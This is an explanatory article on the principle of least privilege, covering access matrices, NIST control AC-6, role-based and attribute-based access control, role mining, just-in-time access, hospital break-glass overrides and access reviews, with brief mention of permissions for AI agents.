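# The principle of least privilege, and why it is hard to enforce for people and AI agents

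## What does least privilege ask for?

The principle of least privilege is the computer security rule that every user and program should have only the permissions needed for its job. It is part of access control, the branch of security that deals with who may do what with an organisation's files, programs and machines. The classic statement of the rule dates from 1975, when many people often shared one large computer. The rule now appears in government standards, university courses and organisations' rulebooks.

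### Identity, permission and policy

A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading one file. Many firms call it an entitlement. A principal is a person, program or AI agent that an organisation grants permissions to. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use the permissions attached to it. An AI agent is a language model that is connected to credentials and tools (functions it can call, such as searching a mailbox) and chooses its own actions towards a goal.

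When a clerk types her password, the computer authenticates her by checking that she is who she claims to be. It must decide separately whether she is authorised to open the payroll, and it can refuse even after confirming her identity. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the list of everyone booked on his own flights. Both have logged in correctly, but the airline may want to keep the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

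Decisions of this kind make up an access policy, and a table can hold them. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described such a table as an access matrix, with a row for each principal, a column for each resource, and in each cell the operations open to that principal. For an invented firm with three employees it might look like this:

| | Salary file | Invoice log | Staff handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
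| Meera, payroll clerk | read, write | none | read |
| Tom, accounts clerk | none | read, write | read |
| Ruth, file administrator | change who has access | change who has access | read, write |

The firm has granted ten permissions. Real tables are much larger and mostly empty, so Lampson thought it impractical to store one whole. Some systems store the columns, so each file has an access control list of the principals who may use it. Others store the rows, so each principal has a list of what it may use. With lists attached to files, anyone can quickly find out who may open the salary file, but finding everything Meera may open means checking every file in the firm.

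### The 1975 definition and its reasons

Any table of this form is a policy, even one that grants every permission in every cell. Least privilege restricts which permissions the cells should contain. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that programs and users "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

Their main reason is that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. Matt Bishop's textbook chapter *Design Principles* applies the rule to a mail server, a program that accepts messages from the internet and places them in a folder for delivery. The server needs to use a network port, create files in that folder, and alter each file until it finishes writing the message. It doesn't need access to users' own files. Bishop applies the same limit to the mail administrator's account, so an attacker who takes it over can wreck only the mail system. In contrast,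 the UNIX root account can read, write or delete any file, so someone who uses it to make backups can also destroy the files.

Saltzer and Schroeder also expected fewer unintended uses of privilege, because fewer privileged programs would interact with one another. They added that misuse would be easier to investigate, since auditors have to examine every program that holds the misused privilege. An audit of changes to the salary file is short if only three programs can alter it, but may never finish if every program in the firm can. These reasons apply even when an employer trusts its staff, because careful people also make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder.

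Saltzer and Schroeder give the military rule of need-to-know as an example of least privilege. Under that rule, officials receive only the information their duties require, and Bishop notes that they cannot pass on what they do not know. Least privilege is broader than need-to-know because it limits actions such as deleting a record or changing a setting, as well as access to information.

Bishop spells out two points that the 1975 sentence leaves open. A principal's permissions should depend on its function, not its identity, so a director has no claim to the salary file merely because she is a director. And if an action requires extra permissions, the principal should give them up as soon as the action is over. Current teaching includes this time limit in the rule itself. In Portland State University's 2026 course notes, *Access Control and Authorization*, a principal should hold the rights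 it needs "for only as long as it needs them".

### Excess and shortfall

The rule is easier to examine when stated as sets. For one principal at one moment, let *G* be the set of permissions granted and *N* the set that the job needs. Then

- excess = *G* − *N*, the permissions that the principal holds and does not need;
- shortfall = *N* − *G*, the permissions that the principal needs and does not hold.

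The 1975 definition requires both sets to be empty. "Least" rules out excess permissions, and "necessary to complete the job" rules out missing ones, because a clerk without them could not complete the job.

The shortfall and the excess both change over time, even if nobody edits the table. Suppose Tom covers for Meera while she is on leave. On Monday he needs to read and write the salary file but has neither permission, so he has a shortfall of two until the firm grants them. When Meera comes back the following week, Tom returns to his usual work and the same two permissions become excess. Tom would have reported the shortfall within the hour because he could not run the payroll, but he has no such reason to report the excess, or even to notice it.

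The sets also depend on how finely the system divides operations, resources and periods. In Bishop's example, a principal that has to add entries to a file, but never alter existing ones, should have the right to append and not the right to write. Tom's work on the invoice log is like this. If the firm's software offers only "read" and "write", the firm can either grant "write", which lets Tom falsify old invoices, or refuse it, which prevents him from entering new ones. No setting eliminates both excess and shortfall. Bishop thinks most systems lack the fine divisions that the principle would require, so designers apply it as best they can.

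A system may also divide resources too coarsely to grant only the access that is needed. Saltzer and Schroeder imagine an organisation that wants to open only the salaries under $15,000 in a salary file, which a system that grants or refuses access to whole files cannot do. Systems can group people just as coarsely. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a UNIX system in which a file's owner set one group of permissions for himself and another for all other users, so he could not share a file with one colleague without sharing it with everybody.

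Any figure for how much unneeded access people hold depends on the units chosen, including the period over which need is counted. If Meera runs the payroll on two of the 21 working days in a month, a firm that counts by the month will find no excess in her permission to write to the salary file, while a firm that counts by the day will find that she did not need it on 19 days.

### Defaults, second keys and ease of use

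Saltzer and Schroeder listed least privilege as one of eight design principles, and some of the others directly affect whether an organisation can follow it.

Under fail-safe defaults, a principal has no access until someone grants it. The argument for this is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer wrongly leaves out a permission, the system refuses a legitimate request and somebody soon complains. If the system instead allows everything except what is on a list of prohibitions, a forgotten entry lets people in, and normal use may never reveal it. This is the same difference as between Tom's shortfall and his excess, applied to the design of the whole system. Refusing by default also causes more interruptions.

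Separation of privilege means that a mechanism should need two keys to unlock it, held by different people or programs. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to unlock the mechanism. Bishop treats this as equivalent to separation of duties, which in an office is a rule that no one person may hold two permissions that together allow fraud or serious error. His example is a company that requires two officers' signatures on any check for more than $75,000. Least privilege alone would not stop a finance officer from stealing by signing large checks, because her job requires permission to sign them. The second signature protects against harm done through permissions that a job requires.

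Psychological acceptability means that protection is easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine. Saltzer and Schroeder add that people make mistakes when they have to translate what they want to protect into a very different technical language. In Bishop's strict formal version, security should not make a resource any harder to reach. He concedes that in practice designers accept a small, reasonable burden, and that the limit depends on how often people face it. A password on each file may be tolerable on a mainframe but not on an interactive system, where people open files all the time.

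This last principle is in tension with least privilege. Dividing privileges more finely reduces the excess, but it also gives people more settings to understand and more occasions when they have to ask for access.

### Permission and effective authority

Ruth, the file administrator in the table, has no permission to read the salary file, but she is allowed to change who has access to it. So she can add "read" to her own cell, open the file, and remove the entry afterwards. Her effective authority, meaning everything she can cause to happen, directly or through other programs and people, includes reading every salary in the firm.

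Saltzer and Schroeder raise the problem by asking whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could access file X. To answer, one must check O'Hara's own permission on the file, then whether he can change the list of people with access, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. The problem arises even in simple systems. In the simplest scheme of sharing that Harrison and colleagues could think of, the owner of a file may give anyone, including himself, any right to it except ownership.

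Harrison and colleagues then asked whether a general procedure could answer questions like the one about O'Hara, by taking a table and the commands that alter it and determining whether a particular principal can ever acquire a particular right. They proved that no algorithm can do this for every possible protection system. Someone can still settle the question for a particular system. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for a restricted class in which each command makes a single change to the table, though they admitted that such systems are "not terribly realistic". An organisation may well be able to work out what Ruth can reach, but no single method will work for every set of rules its software might follow.

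Programs create a second gap between permission and authority. In an example Karp (2026) gave on a computer-security mailing list, a user has permission to call a service, which updates a database in response. The user has no permission on the database but has the authority to make that update. An inspector who read only the database's access list would miss the user.

A program in the middle can also narrow what people reach. Saltzer and Schroeder describe programs that have sole direct access to some data and release only limited information from it, such as an average. A manager who can call such a program could learn the average salary without seeing any individual salary, a restriction the firm's table of files could not express. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that supposed proofs that certain designs could not enforce basic policies, such as withdrawing access, were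 mistaken because they considered only the arrangement of access rights. A list of permissions can therefore overstate or understate what someone can do, and comparing the sets *G* and *N* is a fair test of least privilege only if *G* covers effective authority.

### The rule as a formal control

Many organisations encounter the principle of least privilege as control AC-6 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AC-6 requires an organisation to follow the principle by giving users, and the programs that act for them, only the authorised access they need for the tasks it has assigned. The catalogue's fifth revision dates from September 2020, and a minor update in August 2025 left AC-6 unchanged.

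Read literally, AC-6 forbids excess access but does not require sufficient access, so a firm that left its staff unable to work would not breach it. It also defines need by the tasks the organisation assigns, not by what an employee might find convenient. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, and thought a violation called for a careful review of the design. AC-6, by contrast, is a requirement, and an assessor can find an organisation in breach of it.

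NIST adds ten enhancements. One has organisations review privileges periodically and remove or reassign them where necessary, because needs change with missions, technologies and threats. Another has administrators use an ordinary account for work that involves no security functions. A third addresses the gap that Karp describes. NIST warns that if a program runs with higher privileges than the person who starts it, that person may indirectly gain more privileges than the organisation assigned, so organisations should prevent the software they specify from running that way. A neighbouring control on separation of duties, AC-5, applies to Ruth's case. Under it, the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records, so Ruth could still give herself access to the salary file but could not erase the record of having done so.

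Much of AC-6 consists of blanks for the organisation to fill in, including how often to review privileges and whose to review. Sometimes a regulator fills them in. *Access Control*, from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, extends the restriction on highly privileged software to all software except what is explicitly documented. Other organisations add their own wording. TAMU-CC's *AC-6 Least Privilege*, the version in force at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, requires users to work with least privilege for routine tasks and raise their privileges only when a specific action needs it. AC-6 itself contains no method for working out which access a task needs, so each organisation has to find its own.

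## How do organisations decide what each employee may access?

Organisations write access policies in three main forms, and one policy can combine them. Suppose a financial adviser in a bank branch tries to view a customer's account. If the bank uses access control lists, the computer looks for her name on the list attached to that account. If it uses roles, the computer checks whether people in her job may view accounts. If it uses rules over attributes, the computer compares facts about her with facts about the account, such as whether both belong to the same branch. All three may give her access, but they differ in how much work they take to keep correct and in what unneeded access they tend to leave in place.

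### Lists attached to each resource

Access lists make it easy to let one person use one resource. A file's owner can add a colleague's name without anyone first defining the colleague's job. Sinclair and Smith, in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, call this discretionary access control because the owner has full discretion. They warn that it soon becomes hard to guarantee anything about the system as a whole.

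Before 1990, most mainframe applications at Dresdner Bank, a large German bank, had their own access files, and administrators entered each employee's rights by hand in each one. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank*, by Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, reports that this work grew with the number of staff and was prone to error. By 2001 the bank had about 40,000 users and more than 60 applications under central control. With separate access files, administrators would have had to maintain up to 2.4 million combinations of user and application.

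Administrators can shorten an access list by putting people into a group and listing the group. They then have to decide which permissions apply when someone belongs to two groups with different permissions, or has a personal permission that differs from the group's. Steve Crocker, a computer scientist formerly at the US defence research agency ARPA, told Sinclair and Smith that every year he asked trainee administrators to write UNIX file permissions for a simple, natural office structure. Each trainee handed in a policy, but closer inspection showed that none of the policies worked.

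Access lists tend to leave old access in place. An entry stays until somebody deletes it, and if it contains only a name, an administrator who finds it two years later cannot tell why the person was given access or whether they still need it.

### Roles

A role is a named bundle of permissions for everyone who does a certain job. Role-based access control places roles between people and permissions, so administrators no longer connect the two directly. If *U* is the set of users, *R* the set of roles and *P* the set of permissions, the policy consists of two relations:

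- *UA*, a set of pairs (*u*, *r*), each giving user *u* the role *r*;
- *PA*, a set of pairs (*r*, *p*), each putting permission *p* into role *r*.

User *u* holds permission *p* exactly when some role *r* connects them, with (*u*, *r*) in *UA* and (*r*, *p*) in *PA*.

This saves a lot of work when many people do the same job. If 200 payroll clerks each need 30 permissions, a direct table has 6,000 entries, while a role needs 200 entries in *UA* and 30 in *PA*. When the firm installs a new payroll program, an administrator adds one permission to the role, and all 200 clerks get it. Crampton, Eiben and colleagues (2024) note in *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* that the saving depends on having few roles relative to users and permissions.

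Organisations use the term "role-based access control" more loosely than researchers do. In *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) complained that it had no single authoritative definition, and the American National Standards Institute adopted NIST's model in 2004. Even so, Sinclair and Smith found practitioners who called any system role-based if it granted access according to a person's job rather than their name.

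Roles are too broad whenever people with the same job title need different access. If one payroll clerk in 200 handles overseas staff, the firm must either give all 200 access to the overseas files or create a second role for her. Several medical institutions told Sinclair and Smith that they let every clinician who logs in see any patient's data. The institutions found narrower limits too complex to define, and wrongly refusing a clinician access could lead to a patient's death. Purchased software can also come with ready-made roles. *A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) recommends that firms base roles on their own job functions and review, restrict or replace any vendor's default role that has broad or administrative permissions.

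Many role systems let a senior role inherit every permission of a junior one, so administrators enter only the senior role's additional permissions. Schaad and colleagues compare two roles at Dresdner Bank. A financial analyst with the rank of clerk has 16 access rights in three applications, and one with the rank of group manager has those 16 and six more. Listing both roles in full takes 38 entries, but inheritance would reduce that to 22.

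The bank's system had no inheritance, and Schaad and colleagues give reasons to be cautious about using it. A head of division might inherit rights from the rank below that he does not need for his own work. Inheritance can also break separation of duties. In their example of a software company, the project manager should not inherit the senior programmer's right to read the code repository, because he might ship bad code before the programmer releases it. If a junior role later needs a right that the senior role should not have, administrators have to dismantle that part of the hierarchy.

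A firm that uses roles can express **separation of duties** as a list of conflicting pairs of roles. If a user already has one role in a pair, the software refuses to assign the other. In a looser version, a user may hold both roles but can activate only one in a session. Either version fails if an administrator puts the permissions that should be kept apart into a single role, or if a senior role inherits from both roles in a pair, so the firm also has to check which permissions each role ends up with.

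Schaad and colleagues distinguish separation of duties, which splits a task into parts for different people, from dual control, which requires at least two people to complete a single task. By these definitions, requiring two signatures on a large cheque would be dual control.

### A bank with 1,300 roles

Dresdner Bank replaced its separate access files with a central role system that it built itself. Each role combines a rank, such as clerk or group manager, with a job function, such as financial analyst. The bank's 65 ranks and 368 functions allowed 23,920 combinations, but only about 1,300 were in use in 2001 because some combinations, such as a secretary on the board, matched no real job. Each role in use had about 31 users on average, though Schaad and colleagues note that the distribution was uneven.

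When the financial adviser starts an application, she identifies herself with a smartcard and a password. The application stores no permissions for her, so it sends her personnel number and its own identifier to the central system, which returns a profile of her rights in that application. This took about 85 milliseconds, and the system sent around 42,000 profiles a day.

The bank divided control over the policy among three groups. The personnel department defined the roles and assigned people to them, and a nightly transfer copied its data into the access system. Each application's administrators defined its rights as code numbers, such as 203 for opening a new account, and a second person had to confirm any change. The central administrators connected roles to applications without knowing what the numbers meant. This division made it harder for one person to design and grant a harmful combination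 of rights, but it also meant the central administrators couldn't judge whether a role needed right 203.

Several limits of the system gave employees more access than they needed. Most employees were supposed to have one role, but a person covering for a sick colleague could have up to four. The system had no sessions, so she held the rights of all her roles as soon as she logged in. She also could not take over only part of the colleague's access. The system could not limit a right by amount either, for example by letting an employee sign contracts only up to DM 100,000.

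The case study is good evidence that a large firm can operate with a manageable number of roles. It is weaker evidence about least privilege, because the number of roles depends on how the bank described its jobs, and Schaad and colleagues did not measure how many of each role's rights people needed.

### Rules over attributes

At Dresdner Bank, the financial adviser's role alone did not let her open an account. The application also checked her branch and blocked her from accounts at other branches. The bank had about 1,000 branches in its main German business, so enforcing this limit with roles alone would have required about 1,000 versions of the adviser role. A single rule based on attributes can set the same limit by allowing a request if the user is an adviser and her branch is the account's branch.

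Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *NIST SP 800-162*, a guide for US federal agencies, define attribute-based access control in these terms. The system evaluates attributes of the person, the resource, the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. An engineering firm might let someone read a design file if

- her department is engineering;
- her location is the site that owns the file;
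- the file's project is among her current projects.

When an employee changes projects, somebody updates one field in her record, and she loses access to the old project's files and gains access to the new one's. No administrator has to edit the files' access lists or create a role for each combination of department, site and project. Rules can also set limits by amount, such as the DM 100,000 limit on contracts, if the system can read the amount in the contract.

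A rule that grants access by attributes, such as department or project, covers everyone who matches it, including people its writer never considered. "Anyone in finance may read invoices" includes next year's trainees. The attributes must also be accurate. If nobody removes an engineer from a finished project, she keeps access to its files, and anyone who can edit the project field can in effect grant access to others. To find out who can open a given file, an administrator has to test the rule against every employee, and the answer may change during the day if the rule depends on the time or the person's location.

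### Deriving roles from existing permissions

A firm that grants access by role must first decide what access each role includes. It can work from the top down by studying its jobs and processes and defining a role for each. Sinclair and Smith describe this as slow at first but easier to maintain later. One senior security specialist they interviewed thought it ludicrous to gather managers and users to map all the access they need. He said the managers and users did not have the time and could never write down every nuance of the work.

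Role mining works from the bottom up. It takes the table of permissions that people already have and searches for roles that would reproduce it. Tripunitara (2024), in *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration*, gives a table of five users and five permissions. With invented names in place of the symbols, it looks like this, where 1 means that the person has the permission:

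| | Read invoices | Enter invoices | Export bank details | Read payroll | Run reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Four roles reproduce it exactly:

| Role | Permissions | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoices, enter invoices | Asha, Carla, Dev |
| 2 | Read invoices, export bank details | Asha, Ben, Carla |
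| 3 | Read payroll | Ben, Eve |
| 4 | Run reports | Carla, Dev, Eve |

In matrix form, the search has factored the original table into a matrix of people and roles and a matrix of roles and permissions:

```
1 1 1 0 0     1 1 0 0     1 1 0 0 0
1 0 1 1 0     0 1 1 0     1 0 1 0 0
1 1 1 0 1  =  1 1 0 1  ∧  0 0 0 1 0
1 1 0 0 1     1 0 0 1     0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 1 1     0 0 1 1
```

The multiplication works as usual, except that "and" replaces multiplying and "or" replaces adding. Carla's row in the first factor is 1 1 0 1, so she gets every permission in roles 1, 2 and 4.

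Three roles would not be enough, because four of the entries in the table each need a separate role. These are Asha's permission to enter invoices, Ben's to export bank details, Carla's to run reports and Eve's to read payroll. One role can account for two entries only if both people hold both permissions, and in any pair of these four, at least one person lacks the other's permission.

Checking a proposed set of roles is quick, but finding the smallest set is hard because there are so many candidates. Five permissions can form 31 bundles and 30 permissions can form more than a billion, and the search must find the smallest combination of bundles that fits everyone. The problem is NP-hard, so on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the table. Tripunitara adds that, on the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can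 guarantee even an approximation within a factor of *n*^δ of the minimum, where *n* is the size of the input and δ is any number between 0 and 1. According to *Mining Domain-Based Policies* (2023), deriving attribute rules from an existing table is also NP-hard.

Real tables can be easier than the worst case. Tripunitara tried a shortcut from earlier research on ten older test tables. It completely solved seven and reduced the other three to fewer than 100 entries each. On 37 newer tables, it solved only three. It left 501 entries in one small table, which a standard solver could not finish in a day. Tripunitara's own method found the exact minimum for more than half of the newer tables.

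Even a perfect solution would not give least privilege, because the factoring must reproduce every 1 in the table, including permissions that employees no longer need. Suppose the firm let Asha, Ben and Carla export bank details for an audit last year and never withdrew the permission. Role 2 then includes it, and the firm may give role 2 to the next employee who needs to read invoices, who could then export bank details too. If the firm had removed the three old permissions first, it would still have needed four roles, but role 2 would have included only the permission to read invoices.

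*PRISM* (2026), a paper on permissions for AI agents, also criticises role mining in general for fitting the historical record without checking that people need the permissions in it. *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise* accepts that existing tables contain mistakes and that matching them makes matters worse, so it describes methods that reproduce only a certain percentage of the table. These methods may remove a permission that one person holds by mistake, but if three people have the same leftover permission, it looks like part of a shared job. The methods may also remove a rare permission that is necessary, such as one that a single employee uses to close the annual accounts.

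Mined roles may also fail to correspond to any job. In *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, a 2007 field study, Sinclair, Smith and colleagues watched a financial firm prepare to use software that grouped people by the similarity of their permissions. They raised the possibility that people with the same job would be scattered across several mined roles. To change the access for that job, the firm might have to split or merge roles from the start. They thought other information, such as whether an employee was temporary or permanent, could produce better groups.

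### Few broad roles or many narrow ones

A firm can always reduce the number of roles by giving some people too much or too little access. In the five-person table, merging roles 3 and 4 would leave three roles, but Ben would gain permission to run reports, and Carla and Dev would gain permission to read the payroll. The firm could instead drop role 3, but then Ben and Eve could not read the payroll. It could also give each person a separate role that fits exactly, but that would save no work.

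Crampton and colleagues measured this trade-off on tables from real organisations. They fixed the number of roles and had a solver change as few entries as possible. In some runs it could only remove permissions, in some only add them, and in others do both. One table had 79 users and 231 permissions, with only 4% of its entries filled, and needed 20 roles for an exact fit. With a small number of roles, the runs that could only add permissions made up to 53 times as many changes as the runs that could do both. The runs that could only remove permissions never made more than 2.5% more changes than the runs that could do both. People in a sparse table share few permissions, so a role broad enough for two of them gives each many permissions that only the other uses. If a firm like this one insists on very few roles and does not want to interrupt anyone's work, it therefore has to grant many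 permissions that people don't need.

The trade-off was much smaller in a healthcare table with 46 users, where 70% of the entries were already filled. Under either restriction, the number of changes was at most 2.3 times the number in the unrestricted runs.

Narrow roles reduce this excess but take more work to manage. One very large retail bank in the study by Sinclair and colleagues had created 11,000 roles to control nearly 22,000 applications. A team spent two years developing them, and the bank expected reviewing them to remain a significant task. At another firm, a team estimated that the simple roles that followed naturally from its existing applications would greatly outnumber its employees. Dresdner Bank had far fewer roles, 1,300, but its system covered only about 60 applications.

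### One employee from joining to leaving

Sinclair and colleagues use a hypothetical accounts-payable clerk, who pays a company's bills, to show how an employee's access can go wrong over a career. The clerk's permissions should change when he joins, moves to a new job and leaves. One firm they studied planned to have each of these events trigger an update to an employee's roles.

When an employee joins a firm, the personnel department records his job, and he receives the role for that job, such as one that lets him write cheques. The firm does not have to choose his permissions one by one or copy them from a colleague.

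Later he is promoted. His new job lets him edit and delete the records of cheques, but he keeps his permission to write cheques so that he can help at busy times. He can now write himself a cheque and delete the record. Sinclair and colleagues call such a conflict a toxic combination. It can arise from good intentions, and the old permission may not be excessive, because he still uses it. He might therefore keep it under least privilege alone, but separation of duties would forbid it.

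How easily a promoted clerk keeps his old permission to write cheques depends on the form of the policy. On an access list, his name stays until someone deletes it. A rule that lets only accounts-payable clerks write cheques would stop applying to him once his job title changed. If the firm uses roles, the promotion should remove his old role when it adds the new one, and if the two roles are declared to conflict, the software would refuse any request to hold both. Dresdner Bank's system could have let him hold both, since it allowed up to four roles at once and had no sessions to prevent them from being active together. Even a declared conflict would not stop him if his manager had the cheque program's administrator add him directly, outside the role system. Instead of letting him keep the permission, the firm could ask another clerk to help at busy times, or give him the old role for a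 fixed period while suspending his access to the records.

When an employee leaves, he should lose every role. At Dresdner Bank, deleting him from the personnel database removed his roles, but it also erased his work unless colleagues had taken steps to save it. The bank also had hundreds of consultants and temporary staff at any time, who were not in that database. The central administrators created their accounts and connected them directly to applications. When a project ended, the administrators usually deactivated the accounts instead of deleting them, because many of the consultants soon came back to work on another project.

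## How is access limited in time and checked after it is granted?

Even a well-designed role gives an employee its permissions all the time, whether or not she is using them. Security staff call this standing access. Meera, the payroll clerk, has standing access to the salary file, although she runs the payroll on only two days a month. Her firm could give her the permission for less time, and it could check later whether she still needs it and how she has used it.

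### A just-in-time request

Under just-in-time access, an employee asks for a permission when a task requires it and loses it after a set time. NCSC New Zealand's *Principle of least privilege*, guidance from the country's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests that organisations consider it for privileged accounts, such as those of administrators. Suppose Lena, a database administrator, has to repair a damaged table in her firm's customer database. A typical request would go like this:

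1. The firm has already decided that Lena is eligible to request write access to this database. Until she makes a request, she cannot change anything in it.
2. At 14:00 she asks for write access for one hour and gives a reason, such as the number of the fault report.
3. The request goes to a colleague who is responsible for the database. He checks that the fault is real and that the repair needs write access, then approves.
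4. The access software issues a credential that works only for this database and only until 15:00.
5. Lena repairs the table. The database logs her commands, and the access software logs her request, her reason and the approver's name.
6. At 15:00 the credential stops working. If she needs more time, she has to make a new request.

If Lena makes three such requests a week, she holds write access for three hours out of 168, or less than 2% of the time. Someone who uses her stolen password outside those three hours can't change the database without first getting a request approved.

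Some widely used software already issues credentials of this kind. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of GitHub, a service that stores programmers' code. GitHub can issue an app a token that expires after one hour and covers only named collections of code and named permissions. To end access sooner, a firm needs a way to cancel the token early, or a program between the app and GitHub that checks each use.

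### Where just-in-time access breaks

The procedure protects little if approval is automatic. According to Parkinson and colleagues, commercial products grant temporary access automatically, after approval or not at all, depending on the role or how sensitive the access is. With automatic approval, nobody compares Lena's reason with the fault report, so an attacker who controls her account can get the same credential by making the same request. The firm still gets an expiry time and a log entry. A human approver adds protection only if he knows enough to recognize a bad request and is willing to refuse it.

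Long sessions also undo much of the benefit. If Lena requests eight hours of write access every workday morning, she holds it for 40 hours a week, including the time she spends on work that doesn't need it.

Expiry also doesn't undo what someone did while they had access. During her hour, Lena could copy the customer table, and she would still have the copy at 15:01. If her temporary permissions let her create accounts, she could create one with permanent write access. Like Ruth, the file administrator, she would have more effective authority than her list of permissions suggests. The firm can reduce that authority by leaving the power to grant access out of her temporary permissions.

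Many organisations keep a few accounts with permanent, high-level access for emergencies such as service outages. The paper *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that these accounts often contribute to the incidents they are meant to solve, and attributes a breach at Microsoft to an attacker's use of an account with permanent, high-level access. It proposes instead that an emergency account have no permissions except to request temporary ones. Several people would have to approve the request, and any use of the account would immediately alert the security team.

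This would remove a tempting target, but it only works if the approvers are awake and the approval software is running, and the emergency may be that the software has failed. A firm that keeps one permanent account for that case can at least attach the same alert to it.

### Separate accounts for administrators

Lena also reads email, browses the web and writes reports, none of which requires administrator permissions on the database. NCSC New Zealand therefore recommends giving an administrator one account for administration and a second, with fewer permissions, for everyday use. If Lena opens a malicious attachment in her everyday account, it runs with only that account's permissions. She is also less likely to delete a table by mistake while doing other work.

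The separation is weaker if she uses both accounts on the same laptop, because a malicious program there may be able to record her administrator password. The administrator account is also still a form of standing access unless the firm combines the two measures and gives the account special permissions only after someone approves a request.

NCSC New Zealand asks organisations to justify administrative access by naming an action that requires it, and to record the justification for later reviews. A chief information officer who wants oversight should get alerts and reports about administrators' actions instead of an administrator account. The guidance also recommends sending logs of those actions to a separate central server, which makes them harder for administrators to alter, and setting alerts for unexpected events, such as changes at unusual times of day.

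### Breaking the glass in hospitals

Lena's repair can probably wait ten minutes for an approver, but a patient in an emergency department may not be able to. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a 2009 doctoral thesis, states that care is often too unpredictable to fit strict access rules and concludes that clinicians need to be able to bypass access control in emergencies and other unexpected situations.

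Many hospitals allow this through a procedure called break-glass access, or self-authorisation. The software first refuses the clinician, who can then override the refusal. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes three conditions for an override: the clinician must give a justification, the system automatically logs the access, and somebody reviews it afterwards. A clinician interviewed for a Swiss study, *What’s the best way to document information concerning psychiatric patients?*, said that when she needs the file of a patient in another department, she sees a notification that she is going beyond her usual access. She has to state a reason, such as an emergency or a request for her expert opinion, and the system records it.

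Nobody approves an override beforehand, so the only protection against curiosity or malice is the prospect that someone will read the log. This works best when overrides are rare, because each one then stands out.

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined a hospital's access logs and found that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) cite figures from Norway showing that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by self-authorisation, and that about 45% of users had opened records this way.

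Rostad and Edsberg concluded that auditing their hospital's log for misuse was infeasible because the log was huge and many of the reasons recorded in it were preset options or too vague to be informative. When thousands of entries have the reason "needed for treatment", an auditor cannot use it to identify a clinician who was looking up a neighbour.

The same log can also show where ordinary permissions fall short, because a clinician with a genuine need to override a refusal lacks access that her work requires. Rostad and Edsberg started from the more informative reasons in the log to work out how the hospital could meet those needs without exceptions. They thought that more structured and detailed logs could help hospitals reduce overrides. If half of a hospital's records require an override, its ordinary permissions are probably too narrow, and it will have to widen them before an override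 can serve as a warning again.

### Searching the logs by machine

Even a log without overrides can be too long for people to read. Fabbri and LeFevre report in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) that the University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million access records from a single system in one week. Hospitals commonly checked their logs by hand, after a complaint or to see who had opened the files of well-known people. This left ordinary patients with little protection unless they suspected something.

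Fabbri and LeFevre proposed software that looks for an innocent explanation of each access, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the file. Auditors would then examine only the unexplained accesses. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), which reviews this line of research, reports that such explanations covered over 94% of accesses. Explaining 94% of 4 million weekly accesses would still leave 240,000, far too many to investigate one by one. An explanation also shows only that a clinician had a plausible reason to open the file. A doctor who has an appointment with a patient may still look at parts of the record unrelated to the appointment.

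Other researchers have looked for unusual behaviour instead. In 2014, Menon and colleagues compared each user's accesses with those predicted from the habits of similar users. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* notes that they used historical data from one site and left out details such as the time of day. It also found that early research in general lacked validated measures of success. Yeng and colleagues tested several detection methods, but on simulated logs. The best precision was 0.655 in one part of their tests, meaning that about a third of the alarms were false, and 0.998 in another. Results on simulated logs depend on how the researchers imagined misuse, so a hospital can't use either figure to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

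### How an access review works

An access review checks the permissions themselves, whereas the methods so far check what people did with their access. Managers or system owners periodically go through people's permissions and confirm or withdraw each one. A manager usually receives a list of her staff's permissions, while a system owner receives a list of everyone who can use the system. NCSC New Zealand's guidance also recommends reviewing the permissions in each role. Confirming that Tom should have the accounts clerk's role achieves little if the role includes a permission that no accounts clerk needs. The guidance recommends reviewing administrators' permissions more often than other people's.

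Reviewers often have only part of the information they need. A manager at Dresdner Bank might know exactly what her financial advisers do but not recognise an access right from its code number. The application's owner would recognise the right but might not know whether an adviser in another branch still uses it.

Sinclair and colleagues observed an access review at a large investment bank as several teams were finishing it. Employees first went through their own permissions and gave up any they knew they did not need. Their managers then reviewed what was left. In the first stage, employees gave up 15% of their access to whole applications, which was more than the security staff had expected. Knowing that their managers would look next may have encouraged them. The full review reduced most employees' active permissions by 30–50%.

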